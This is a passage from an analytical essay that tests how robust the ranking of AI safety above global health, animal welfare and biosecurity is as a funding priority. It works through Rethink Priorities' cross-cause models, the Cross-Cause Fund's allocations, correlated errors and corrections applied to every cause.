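Only the career calculator discounts for replaceability, counting 30% of the impact. Applying the same discount to the other estimates would roughly triple their costs. The last three would still be well below GiveWell's benchmark, but the estimate for Open Philanthropy's funding would rise to about $5,200, near the top of the benchmark range.

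### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The best-supported inputs are GiveWell's cost per life and the number of births, from United Nations data. The size of the field comes from an incomplete count. The student based the output of junior researchers on a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, which found that the less productive half of academics produced 15% of the work. That figure was measured, but in a different setting. Humanity's long survival gives some support to estimates of natural extinction risk, but the calculator's 2% per generation is a deliberately pessimistic guess that also covers nuclear war and pandemics.

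Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. The student's figure of 5% per doubling came from a forum commenter who suggested 5 to 10%, and Denkenberger and colleagues used a range that spans a factor of 100. In another forum model, the total cost of solving alignment ranges from $1 billion to $1 trillion. Surveys provide estimates of the probability of catastrophe, though they only record people's judgements. The chance that a catastrophe is permanent, the counterfactual share, and the 10% of their value that health donations are assumed to keep after AGI are all guesses.

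The numbers with evidence behind them could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the ranking much. Most of the difference between the estimates comes from the effectiveness of research, which has the least evidence. Shrinkage should also have the most effect there, and a prior centred on typical research projects would lower the microdoom figures a lot.

### Better projects in lower-ranked causes

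Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, that could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. The next dollar for resilient foods did 100 times as much for the long-term future as the next dollar for AI safety in one of their models, and 400 times as much in the other. After $100 million of spending, it still did four to six times as much. The survey behind one of the models is weak evidence because only eight of 32 researchers answered, and four of those eight were affiliated with an organisation that works on resilient foods.

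The comparison still shows how a small, neglected project can be more cost-effective than AI safety work even if AI is the larger problem. In a related paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50 to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for a collapse of industry would be more cost-effective than AI safety, but they concluded that AI safety was more important and should receive more money overall. A donor with $1 million and a foundation with $1 billion could therefore accept the same estimates and put different causes first.

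### A project that almost always does nothing

Rethink Priorities released a model in 2023 that simulates individual projects, with default inputs that users can change. For a small project on AI misalignment, the default is a 96.4% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good, and a bad effect is 30% as large as a good one. The project therefore has about a 2.5% chance of lowering the risk and a 1.1% chance of raising it.

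The median effect is zero, and so is every other percentile from about the 2nd to the 97th. Even a successful project lowers the risk by only 1 to 55 in a million, so the chance that it prevents a catastrophe is at most about 1.4 in a million. But the mean is positive:

$$0.0252\,x-0.0108\times0.3\,x\approx0.022\,x$$

where $x$ is the reduction if the project succeeds. The possibility of harm lowers the mean by only 13%. A donor who follows medians would never fund such a project, and one who follows means might fund many of them.

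One user, commenting on Rethink Priorities' announcement, listed the model's default results. The small misalignment project produced 1,718 healthy years per $1,000, compared with 21 for work at GiveWell's funding threshold and 714 for cage-free campaigns. That is 82 times the figure for global health but only 2.4 times the figure for animal welfare. Small projects on biological risk and nuclear safety produced more, at about 8,900 and 48,000 respectively. A small project on AI misuse produced 269,000, more than 150 times as much as the misalignment project.

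Those numbers can't support a ranking. Results for existential risk changed from run to run. This user got 1,611 healthy years per $1,000 for a misalignment megaproject costing billions of dollars, and another user got 154. The megaproject's default chance of doing nothing is also 97.3%, higher than the small project's. One commenter thought that $8 billion should buy much better odds of success. Derek Shiller, who helped design the model, replied that alignment might be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough that the money wouldn't be needed. He found it plausible that the project had a higher chance of having an effect but a lower chance that the effect would be good. He advised putting very little trust in the defaults, because the team hadn't been able to agree on them.

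The possibility of harm matters far more to a risk-averse donor. In the run that gave 154 healthy years for the megaproject, risk-averse weightings lowered the value to as little as −56. We can see why by applying the weighting function from the previous section, $w(x)=x^k$, to the small project. If success lowers the risk by one in 100,000, the project has a 2.5 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.3 in 10 million chance of causing one. Its value turns negative when $k$ exceeds about 1.13, which is very slight risk aversion. Without the chance of harm, the value would shrink as $k$ rises but never fall below zero.

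Duffy's report for Rethink Priorities found the same pattern for existential risk projects in general. These results, in weighted units per $1,000, are for projects whose benefits last 100 to 1,000 years. The units differ between columns, so results can only be compared within a column.

| Work funded | No risk aversion | Moderate aversion to making no difference | Strong aversion to uncertainty about the change in risk |
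|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project | over 1,000 | below −1,000 | below −1,000 |
| Conservative existential risk project | over 100 | below −10 | over 100 |
| Cage-free campaigns | over 1,000 | over 100 | over 100 |
| Malaria nets | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |

The conservative project is more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire. It remains a good option for a donor who values any reduction in the probability of catastrophe, but not for one who wants to have actually prevented a catastrophe.

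### Whether safety research does harm

One commenter on the student's calculator thought its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. They argued that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and worried that work on aligning today's models draws people away from the harder problem of aligning far more capable ones. A second commenter thought even useless research does damage, because it takes up attention and encourages people to believe the problem is closer to solved than it is.

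The student suggested adding a 10% chance that safety research increases the risk. If doubling the research lowers the risk by 10% when the work is good and raises it by 10% when the work is bad, the average reduction falls from 10% to 8%. A 40% chance of harm would leave a 2% reduction, which would cut a hundredfold lead to 20-fold. Above 50%, the work is harmful on average, and counting more future people increases the estimated harm. No other correction can make the value of safety work negative, since a lower risk or a smaller population only shrinks it.

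Denkenberger and colleagues left out the possible harms of AI safety work, reasoning that both AI safety and resilient foods could backfire and that neither was obviously more likely to. But they slightly reduced the value of resilient foods, in case a backup food supply made governments less afraid of nuclear war. They made no similar reduction for AI safety, even though it is at least as easy to describe how that work could cause harm.

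Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present a different argument in *AI Safety*. If AI systems are going to fail eventually, safety measures that only postpone the failure could make it more damaging, because the systems may be more powerful by then. This argument doesn't hold if safety work can prevent the failure altogether, or if the first serious failure would kill everyone anyway. It is most convincing for safety measures that suppress small accidents without fixing their cause, since those accidents might have led people to slow down.

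Defenders of safety research can also reply that the counterfactual share applies to harms as well as benefits. If a company would soon have developed a profitable technique anyway, a researcher who develops it first speeds up AI only a little. Faster progress also has benefits for people alive today, as in Bostrom's model. But neither reply shows that the research does much good, and developing a technique that companies would have developed anyway also adds little to safety.

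The commenter who thought safety research had sped up AI didn't think another input would solve the problem. In their view, nobody should start a career in AI safety unless they can explain how past safety work did harm and how their own will avoid repeating it. They favoured theoretical work that doesn't directly help companies sell AI. Companies have little reason to pay for such work, so it is also less likely to happen without donors. It may therefore have both a lower chance of harm and a higher counterfactual share than the average project. However, researchers can't easily test whether it works, which raises the chance that it has no effect.

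## Models that change several assumptions together

A donor who doubts the probability of catastrophe may also have doubts about company spending, moral weights and the far future. Testing each doubt separately can be misleading, because AI risk might still rank first under any one of them but not under two combined. Rethink Priorities has built two models that let users change many assumptions at once.

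### The 2023 model

Rethink Priorities published the Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model alongside a series of articles on alternatives to maximising expected value. Users enter a range for each uncertain input, such as the chance that a project backfires. The model repeatedly picks a random value from every range and calculates the good done per dollar. Users can then see a project's average good done per dollar and how often it does nothing.

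On the default settings, work on catastrophic risks usually had the highest mean, followed by cage-free egg campaigns and then global health, but the default AI misalignment project had no effect in over 96% of samples. The designers warned against treating these results as a definitive comparison of the causes.

Random sampling can itself make results unreliable when most of the value comes from rare successes. Suppose a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing a million units of good and otherwise does nothing, so its true mean is 100. A run of 10,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing no successes, which gives an estimated mean of zero, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives at least 200. Two users with identical inputs could therefore rank the project very differently. More samples would solve this problem but wouldn't make the inputs more accurate.

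### How the 2026 model scores a fund

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a new model to divide them among eight existing funds. Two, GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund, work on global health and development. Three work on animal welfare. The other three work on catastrophic risks. Sentinel Bio covers biosecurity, and two funds run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy cover nuclear weapons and advanced AI. Rethink Priorities also released the Donor Compass, an online quiz that runs the model with the user's own assumptions.

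For each fund, researchers estimate how much good the next dollar does and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more money. They measure health work in years of life, disability averted and income gains, animal work in years of suffering averted for each species, and catastrophic-risk work in expected years of life saved. They divide the effects into six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and calculate each effect under eight attitudes to risk. Under one, they use the mean, and under others they discount the most optimistic results or give extra weight to harm.

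The donor's values come in afterwards, as a "worldview". A worldview has a moral weight $m_e$ for each kind of effect $e$, a discount factor $d_t$ between 0 and 1 for each period $t$, and one attitude to risk. If $v_{e,t}$ is the size of an effect in a period under that attitude, the fund's score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_e m_e\sum_t d_t\,v_{e,t}$$

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* uses GiveWell's fund as an example. The fund's life-saving work produces 11,706 units in the first five years, then 910, 325 and 65 in the next three periods, and nothing after a century. After applying discount factors of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 to the four periods, the total is about 12,900. Including the benefits of less disability and higher incomes raises it to 20,024.

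The Cross-Cause Fund uses 14 worldviews and gives each a credence, or degree of belief. At launch, it combined them with nine aggregation methods, which are procedures for making a single decision when worldviews conflict. One method assigns each worldview a share of the money equal to its credence and allocates that share according to that worldview. Another averages each fund's scores across worldviews, weighted by credence, and gives the money to the fund with the highest average. The model assumes a budget of $200 million and allocates it $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money. The final split is a weighted average of the splits from all nine methods.

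### What the worked examples fund

The walkthrough applies this procedure to invented donors. The "longtermist" in the table cares only about humans, gives a weight of 0.1 to effects more than 500 years away, and maximises expected value. The "sceptic" has the same values but distrusts the most optimistic results.

| Budget | Worldviews | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Longtermist | Biosecurity 100% |
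| $100 million | Longtermist | Biosecurity 60%, nuclear 40% |
| $10 million | Sceptic | GiveWell 100% |
| $10 million | 80% sceptic, 20% longtermist, each spending its own share | GiveWell 80%, biosecurity 20% |
| $10 million | 80% sceptic, 20% longtermist, with scores averaged | Biosecurity 100% |
| $100 million | 30% sceptic, 70% longtermist, each spending its own share | Biosecurity 40%, nuclear 30%, GiveWell 30% |
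| $100 million | 45% longtermist, 40% sceptic who values animals, 15% sceptic | Animals 40%, biosecurity 27%, nuclear 18%, GiveWell 15% |

The AI fund receives nothing in any of them. The scores behind the examples, which use data from March 2026, explain why.

| Fund | Longtermist's score | Sceptic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $1.12\times10^{31}$ | $-5.18\times10^{29}$ |
| Nuclear weapons | $1.11\times10^{31}$ | $-5.21\times10^{29}$ |
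| AI | $1.10\times10^{30}$ | $-2.71\times10^{31}$ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

The longtermist gives the AI fund about a tenth of the biosecurity fund's score. The AI fund would get money only after diminishing returns had cut the scores of the other two catastrophic-risk funds tenfold, which would take more than $100 million. Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 10% and the biological risk at 3%. If Rethink Priorities' inputs are similar, the gap must come from how much risk each fund can remove and how often its grants backfire. Under longtermist values, all three catastrophic-risk funds score far above global health, but AI doesn't rank first.

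The sceptic's negative scores reflect a discount that applies only to the best results. This attitude gives full weight to all results up to the 97.5th percentile, including the worst. Above that, the weight falls steeply, to 1% at the 99th percentile and practically zero at the 99.9th. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of doing one unit of good, a 1% chance of doing one unit of harm, and otherwise no effect. Its mean is 0.01. Under the sceptic's weights, the good results keep only about 3.5% of their normal influence while the bad results keep all of it, so the mean becomes about −0.0095. A donor who distrusts extreme estimates in both directions would have to discount both ends, and the project might then score close to zero instead of appearing harmful.

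The AI fund does about 50 times worse than the biosecurity fund under this treatment. If we average the two attitudes, the biosecurity fund's score is positive if the longtermist's attitude gets at least about 4% of the weight, while the AI fund's score is positive only if that attitude gets at least about 96%. So on these numbers, a donor with much sympathy for the sceptic could still support biosecurity, but not AI.

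When a budget is divided among worldviews by credence, any ranking of causes based on the split mostly reflects those credences. Animals get 40% in the last example because the worldview that values them has 40% of the credence, and they would still get 40% if cage-free campaigns were half as effective.

### A small weight on the distant future

Clara Torres Latorre, commenting on the launch post, asked whether the results change sharply when the weight on effects beyond 500 years goes from zero to any other number. Duffy, who worked on the model, confirmed that they can. Nearly all the expected value of preventing an existential catastrophe comes more than 500 years from now, so any weight meaningfully above zero gives the catastrophic-risk funds enormous scores.

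We can calculate from the published scores the weight at which each fund would match GiveWell's 20,024 units. The longtermist's weight of 0.1 gives the biosecurity fund $1.12\times10^{31}$ units, so a weight of 1 would give it $1.12\times10^{32}$. The biosecurity fund would therefore match GiveWell at a weight of about $2\times10^{-28}$, and the AI fund at about $2\times10^{-27}$. A donor who maximises expected value would rank both funds above global health at a weight of one in a billion, just as they would at a weight of 1. At a weight of exactly zero, only the next 500 years count, and ordinary disagreements about probabilities and costs matter again.

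Corrections of the size discussed so far make no difference to such a donor. The AI fund's score is about $5\times10^{25}$ times GiveWell's, and dividing that ratio by 3, 8 or 1,000 still leaves it at about $5\times10^{22}$ or more.

But the scores also depend on a future of at least $10^{32}$ years of human life. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have only $10^{19}$. Duffy considered it a weakness that the model largely assumes a temporary time of perils, because the risk might instead stay constant or rise and fall repeatedly. Duffy also suggested that a later version could shrink estimates more the further into the future they extend. Allowing for other patterns of risk and shrinking the estimates would both reduce the numbers in the last period, but the reduction would have to be very large to change how a donor who maximises expected value ranks causes.

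The Cross-Cause Fund limits the influence of these numbers mainly through its choice of worldviews. Five of its 14 worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to effects more than 100 years away. Attitudes to risk matter too. Duffy pointed out that a very risk-averse donor who gives the last period a weight of 1% might avoid some catastrophic-risk funds, because a grant that backfired could permanently harm the same vast future.

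Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version of the model, which replaces the single discount for each period with two. One covers effects that fade or a future smaller than expected, and the other covers uncertainty about whether distant effects are good or bad. The later version also separates distrust of extreme estimates from aversion to risk, and uses six aggregation methods instead of nine.

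### The recommended split and the first grants

At launch, the Cross-Cause Fund gave 46% of its money to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund. One reader complained that animals got two and a half times as much as human welfare, and that AI risk got twice as much as public health. Those ratios imply about 18% for global health and 36% for what the reader called AI risk. Since the three figures add to roughly 100%, the 36% must cover all three catastrophic-risk funds, including money for biosecurity and nuclear weapons, so AI's own share is smaller.

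On its *Cross-Cause Fund* page, Rethink Priorities says it is less confident in how the catastrophic-risk money is divided than in the rest of the split, because the division depends on very uncertain assumptions about how much extinction risk comes from each source. Even if AI received the whole 36% set aside for catastrophic risk, it would get less than animal welfare.

The cause that ranks first for the next dollar may not get the most money, because a fund's score falls as it receives money, until another fund does as much good with the next $2 million. A cause can therefore end up with a small share because its best projects need little money, or because its funds can't use much money effectively. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that global health funds can use more money effectively than animal funds, which is one reason animal funds don't get everything. It also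 attributes AI's limited share to risk aversion and to many AI projects being speculative.

Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first distribution was just over $700,000, divided according to the recommended split at the time. The model's budget is $200 million, allocated in steps of $2 million, so the distribution was about a third of one step. Diminishing returns would give a donor with only $700,000 no reason to spread it, although disagreement between worldviews still would. Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of a larger pool, in effect a "megadonor". This makes sense if other people will supply most of the $200 million. If they won't, the funds that do the most good with their first few million dollars should get more.

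### How far the split depends on its inputs

Rethink Priorities is still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis, but it has already found that views about risk, the far future and animals' moral weight affect how money is split at least as much as cost-effectiveness estimates do. Small changes in the moral weights for invertebrates can move a lot of money because there are so many of them. Small changes in how extinction risk is divided among AI, biological and nuclear threats can also move a lot of money.

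The most informative test so far concerns how AI affects the value of other causes. At launch, the model cut the score of every fund except the AI fund by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI ends the world or makes current charities irrelevant. Marcus Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, chose 40% after informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that AI progress made a 46% share for ordinary animal projects hard to justify. Davis answered that raising the cut to 90% would barely change the animal share, send little more to AI, and reduce the total for catastrophic risks.

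In the walkthrough, a 40% cut lowers the longtermist's score for biosecurity to $6.7\times10^{30}$, still six times the AI fund's. A 90% cut makes the two scores about equal, so the longtermist would only start to split money between the two funds. The sceptic gives the AI fund a negative score, so no cut to the other funds' scores can make the sceptic choose it. A cut that applies equally to animal and health funds doesn't change which of those comes first. Expecting transformative AI soon is therefore not enough to put AI safety first in this model. The donor also has to think the money has a good chance of helping and a low chance of doing harm.

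The later version replaces the 40% cut with a multiplier for each fund and models extinction separately. A multiplier can be above 1, for instance if AI makes it cheaper to monitor conditions on farms.

### Criticism of the moral weights and the team

In a comment on the launch post, Vasco Grilo objected that the Donor Compass quiz leaves out a common view of animals. Users can say that only humans matter, but the next option counts a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's. If welfare were proportional to the number of neurons, a shrimp would count for about a millionth of a human, which is a thousand times less. Davis replied that the quiz was a deliberate simplification and that the advanced mode accepts any weights. That answers the complaint about the quiz, but many donors will see only the default options.

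Grilo also argued that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use to grow feed, and so affect huge numbers of ants and termites in the soil. He thought these effects could be larger than the benefit to hens under moral weights like Rethink Priorities' own, but he didn't know whether they were good or bad. Duffy said the model leaves out such indirect effects because Rethink Priorities doesn't yet have a framework for analysing them fully and equally across all causes.

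Grilo found this inconsistent with including effects more than 500 years away, and another commenter, Nick Laing, agreed that he had a point. Duffy distinguished the two because researchers have published ways to model extinction risk and mostly agree that extinction would be bad, but don't even know whether the effects on soil animals are good or bad. Laing preferred to leave out both. Duffy's distinction is reasonable for a first version, though agreement that extinction is bad doesn't establish that a particular AI grant makes it less likely.

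Laing was mainly concerned about the makeup of the team. He asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animals while none had a special interest in global health. Davis replied that the people Laing listed weren't the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out as a global health researcher, and that health specialists had commented on the assumptions. Davis had also heard the opposite complaints from animal advocates and people who work on catastrophic risks. He asked critics to identify particular inputs that were wrong.

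Both have a point. Specific errors are better evidence of bias than people's backgrounds are, but many of the inputs, including the credences and the 40% cut, are judgements that nobody can show to be wrong, so it matters who made them. Rethink Priorities also discloses that it has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Navigation Fund, which together run five of the eight funds in the model. These five include the AI fund and all three animal funds, so the conflict of interest doesn't clearly favour either cause.

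### An illustration of joint correction

As an illustration, we can also apply two corrections by hand to AI risk's leads over global health from earlier sections. The lead is hundredfold in 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide and twelvefold in Eli Lifland's comparison, which counts only people alive today. The result is only as reliable as the factors we use.

Suppose that counting company safety work divides the value of the next dollar by 3, as it does if companies spend $10 billion and each of those dollars replaces 20 cents of philanthropy. Suppose we also divide the probability of catastrophe by 8, roughly the ratio of the median AI expert's estimate to the median superforecaster's in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

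| Lead over global health | Original | Divided by 3 for company spending | Divided by 8 for probability | Divided by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide | 100 | 33 | 12.5 | 4.2 |
| Lifland, people alive today | 12 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With both corrections applied, AI's hundredfold lead falls to about fourfold. Its twelvefold lead disappears, and global health does twice as much good per dollar. Either correction alone would have left AI ahead.

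These results aren't very stable. If each factor could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the combined correction could be anything from 6 to 96. The hundredfold lead would then be between 1 and 17, and the twelvefold lead between about 0.1 and 2. Lifland started from a 10% risk, so dividing by 8 gives 1.25%. Accepting the superforecasters' 0.38% means dividing by 26 instead, which by itself would put AI behind.

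### Correcting twice for the same error

Multiplying corrections is valid only if each removes a different error. In the illustration, dividing by 3 is a mistake for the 2026 guide, because the guide's $3 billion figure for AI safety already accounts for that much company spending. Dividing only by 8 leaves a lead of 12.5 instead of 4.2.

A low forecast may also already include company safety work. With logarithmic returns, the next philanthropic dollar lowers the risk by

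$$\frac{k\,r_0}{\ln 2\,(P+fC)}$$

where $r_0$ is the risk if nobody did any safety work, $k$ is the share of it that each doubling of effort removes, and $P+fC$ is again the effective total of spending, with company work included. Suppose a superforecaster says 0.38% because they expect companies to solve most of the problem. Using 0.38% for $r_0$ then counts the companies' work in the numerator as well as the denominator. If that explained the whole gap between the forecasts, only the division by 3 would be right, and Lifland's lead would fall to fourfold instead of a half. If the superforecaster instead doubts that AI could kill everyone, however careless the companies were, both corrections belong. Both also belong if each doubling of effort removes a fixed share of whatever risk is left, because a smaller remaining risk then gives the next dollar less to remove.

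Shrinkage can also repeat a correction, since an estimate may be noisy mainly because the probability of catastrophe is uncertain. The AI programme in the earlier worked example had an estimated value of 1,000 times the typical charity, with an error of 1.5 powers of ten. Shrinkage alone lowered its median to 8.4 times the typical charity. If we then divide by 8 because the probability was too high, the median falls to about 1, far below the health programme's 8.3.

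Now suppose half of the estimate's error variance came from the probability, and the new, lower probability is exactly right. We should correct the probability before shrinking, and then shrink less, because the correction removes part of the noise. Dividing 1,000 by 8 gives 125, or 2.1 powers of ten. The remaining error variance is half of $1.5^2$, or 1.125, so the estimate gets a weight of $1/(1+1.125)=0.47$. The result is 0.99 powers of ten, or about 9.7 times the typical charity. AI stays slightly ahead of health, and the median is about nine times as high as when we simply multiplied the corrections.

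Estimates for specific projects may already allow for crowding, which happens when one funder's money replaces another's. The career calculator in the previous section counted only 30% of a researcher's work because someone else might have done the rest. If "someone else" includes company safety teams, also dividing by 3 for company spending counts those teams twice, and the two discounts together leave a tenth of the original value. If the 30% figure accounts only for other applicants for the same job, company spending still needs its own correction. In the Cross-Cause Fund's model, each fund's score falls as it receives more money, but Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the model can't fully account for funders who respond to one another's grants. A separate allowance for those responses would be less likely to repeat a correction already in the model.

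The opposite mistake is to correct only some of the figures that need it. Rethink Priorities estimated how many hens a dollar helps through cage-free campaigns by averaging two sources. The first, the campaigning charity's own report, gave about 2 hens per dollar. The researchers multiplied this by 6 to 15 to include hens helped by bringing reforms forward, then cut the result by 70% because new spending probably achieves less than past spending did. The second, an outside evaluator's estimate, had a mean of 14 hens per dollar, and the researchers didn't cut it. The combined estimate was 10 hens per dollar.

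Grilo pointed out that the evaluator's figure was also an average for past spending, so it needed a cut too, though perhaps a smaller one. Cutting it by the full 70% would lower the combined estimate to about 5 hens per dollar. Making this kind of correction for AI safety but not for cage-free campaigns would overstate the campaigns' advantage by up to a factor of two.

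## Informal arguments for and against the ranking's robustness

Most people choose a cause using shorter arguments about whether to trust the ranking, rather than by running a model. Some of these arguments could be sound even if most of the numbers in the models are wrong.

### Whether a hundredfold lead can absorb the errors

The simplest defence of the ranking is that AI's lead is too large for ordinary mistakes to matter. If we estimate that AI work does 100 times as much good per dollar as global health, that estimate could be ten times too high and AI would still rank ahead. 80,000 Hours argues more generally that differences between problems are often so large that even inaccurate measurements could guide people better than intuition does.

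For example, in the health data that led Benjamin Todd to found 80,000 Hours, the best treatments were about 10 times as cost-effective as the average and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Mistakes in the original analysis had exaggerated the top result, but 80,000 Hours reports that the best treatments stayed on top after correction, still far above the average.

An estimate of AI's lead multiplies several uncertain numbers, so it also matters how their errors combine. Suppose the lead is the product of $n$ inputs, each with an error of $s$ powers of ten, and the errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. The error in the product is

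$$s_{\text{total}}=s\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}$$

If five inputs could each be wrong by a factor of three ($s=0.48$) and their errors are independent, there is about a 3% chance that a hundredfold lead isn't real. The chance rises to 14% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if they are perfectly correlated. A consistent bias is worse, because if all five inputs are 2.5 times too favourable to AI, they exaggerate the lead by a factor of 98, which is almost all of it.

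Some errors probably bias estimates in the same direction, because the same people often choose all the inputs, and because people who think safety research is hopeless are less likely to join the field and publish estimates. Other errors offset each other. For example, someone who overestimates how hard it is to align AI will set the risk too high but the value of research too low.

The argument also depends on which cause comes second. AI's hundredfold lead is over global health, but engineered pandemics are nearly level with AI, so an error far smaller than tenfold could put them first.

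The hundredfold figure may be too large. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, suspects that many charities differ in expected cost-effectiveness by a factor of at most 10 to 100, and by less than about five within a field. 80,000 Hours accepts one reason to expect smaller gaps, which is that work on problems that don't seem pressing can turn out to be useful in unexpected ways. Suppose AI work does 100 units of foreseeable good and health work does 1, but each also has side effects worth 10 units on average. The totals are then 110 and 11, so AI work does 10 times as much good as health work instead of 100 times as much.

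### Agreement among people with different values

technicalities (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, argues that people with almost any values should want to prevent extinction. Suppose you think art is the only thing that makes life worth living. Nobody will make or enjoy art after humanity dies out, so you have a reason to keep humanity alive. The same reasoning works for friendship, knowledge, justice and over a hundred other values.

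The exceptions include people who are nearly certain that nobody can change the risk, people who put those close to them first, and people who think morality is about honouring a value in one's own conduct instead of promoting it in the world. A commenter pointed out that the argument reverses for people who think life contains more bad than good, since extinction would also end all suffering. technicalities replied that few people treat preventing such bad things as their main value.

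For everyone else, the argument shows that reducing existential risk is good. Reducing it is the most important thing to do only if extinction is fairly likely fairly soon and people can do something about it. Even then, the argument covers existential risk in general, so someone who accepts every step could still rank pandemics first.

technicalities admits that such agreement is "often suspicious". Gregory Lewis gave the best-known warning about this. He imagined an opera lover who says that donating to the opera is the best way to support the arts, and then, on meeting someone who cares about human welfare, says that it's the best way to improve that too. Lewis would expect the opera to do some good by both standards, but coming first by both would be a surprising coincidence, and the speaker's love of opera is a likelier explanation. If two options have normally distributed scores on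 two standards, and the correlation between the standards is 0.5, the same option wins on both about two-thirds of the time. With more options, the chance falls.

Lewis mostly had in mind people who claimed that their favourite poverty or animal charity was also best for the far future, but we can ask the same about AI risk. The agreement is easier to explain for AI risk than for the opera, because a single event could kill everyone alive today and prevent all future generations. It is also less surprising than agreement on one charity out of thousands, because AI risk is a broad cause with only a handful of serious rivals. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* adds that if a few ways of doing good are vastly better than the rest, the same ones may be best by several standards.

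However, the different routes to AI risk share most of their inputs. For a person with values $i$, the value of another dollar is roughly

$$r\times e\times V_i$$

where $r$ is the probability of catastrophe, $e$ is the share of it that the dollar removes, and $V_i$ is how bad the catastrophe would be according to those values. Only $V_i$ differs between a longtermist and someone who cares about people alive today. If $r$ is eight times too high, both have overestimated the value of AI work eightfold. Their agreement is like five people reading the same thermometer, which is no evidence that the thermometer works.

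*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* shows how much the ranking depends on $r$. It spreads Toby Ord's estimate of total existential risk, one in six this century, over 100 years to get about 0.17% a year, far above the 0.005% it gives for dying of malaria. A commenter objected that Ord's estimate includes permanent collapse, which some people would survive. Other forecasters' much lower estimates are a bigger problem. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI over the years from 2022 to 2100 gives about 0.005% a year, the same as for malaria.

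Lewis tested the agreement in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), counting only people alive today and assuming a 1% risk of extinction this century. He found that reducing existential risk costs roughly $10,000 per year of life saved. This is about 100 times what GiveWell's top charities spend, but less than the $30,000 or more that Britain's health service will pay for a year of healthy life. By this calculation, reducing existential risk is good on both views but best on only one, as Lewis told people to expect.

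### Applying the corrections to every cause

Defenders of the ranking also object that critics apply corrections only to AI risk. The objection is fair whenever a critic compares a sceptical estimate for AI with standard estimates for other causes, because those standard estimates also rest on weak inputs.

The probability is again the weak input for pandemics. No engineered pandemic has ever threatened civilisation, so the likelihood of one is as much a judgement as the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours claims that one could kill over 90% of people, far more than any pandemic in modern records. The evidence about solutions is better, since researchers can test waste-water monitoring, protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet lights on ordinary diseases. A rule that shrinks noisy estimates would therefore lower the estimates for both causes, but probably AI's more, which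 could be enough to put pandemics first.

For animal welfare, the weak input is how much a hen's or shrimp's suffering counts. Global health has the best data, but its estimates have contained errors as large as AI's lead. One published estimate was that deworming could save a year of healthy life for $3.41. GiveWell found five mistakes in the spreadsheets and raised the figure to $326.43, almost 100 times as much.

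We can illustrate unequal treatment with Eli Lifland's costs per life saved or equivalent. The table multiplies AI's cost by 8, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians. It multiplies the cost of animal work by 15.5, the effect of Laura Duffy's lower moral weights on cage-free campaigns. The other two factors are invented. Biological risk gets 8, on the assumption that sceptics would doubt its probability as much as AI's, and health gets 2 for mistakes in the data.

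| Cause | Lifland's estimate | Only AI corrected | All four corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Animal welfare | $450 | $450 | $7,000 |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Global health | $4,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |

Correcting AI alone drops it from first to third, and correcting every cause puts it back in first place. But its lead over global health falls from 12-fold to threefold, and the order in the last column is fragile. Animal welfare comes first by almost sevenfold if the higher weights for hens are kept, and biological risk comes first if its cost rises less than threefold. Equal treatment means applying the same rule to every cause, and the rule will affect some causes more than others. The complaint that it is unfair to correct only AI is a good reason to reject that comparison, but it doesn't show that AI would rank first in a fair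 one.

### Short timelines and the value of other causes

Another defence of the ranking is that fast AI progress makes work on other problems less valuable, so AI would rank first even if AI work were no better than people thought. A team at Rethink Priorities examined three versions of this argument. In one, well-behaved superintelligent AI soon solves the other problems. In another, misaligned AI kills everyone and the other problems stop mattering. In the third, AI changes the world so much that donors should save their money until things settle down.

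The team doubted that intelligence alone would solve most problems, because people also have to build factories, change laws and persuade the public. There are excellent treatments for HIV, yet one estimate is that political decisions to withdraw the money and infrastructure for delivering them will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. In factory farming, AI might make cultured meat cheap, but meat companies will use AI too, perhaps to make factory farms more profitable. The team thought malaria was easier for AI to solve, because no industry profits from it.

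The second version reduces the value of other work less than it seems to. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone lowers that value by at most 10%, since the work still matters in the other 90% of cases. Waiting is also risky because experts leave a field when funding stops, and funders may find nobody to hire when it resumes. The team also warned that people have overestimated technological upheaval before. In 1951, Bertrand Russell predicted that unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government with a monopoly on major weapons.

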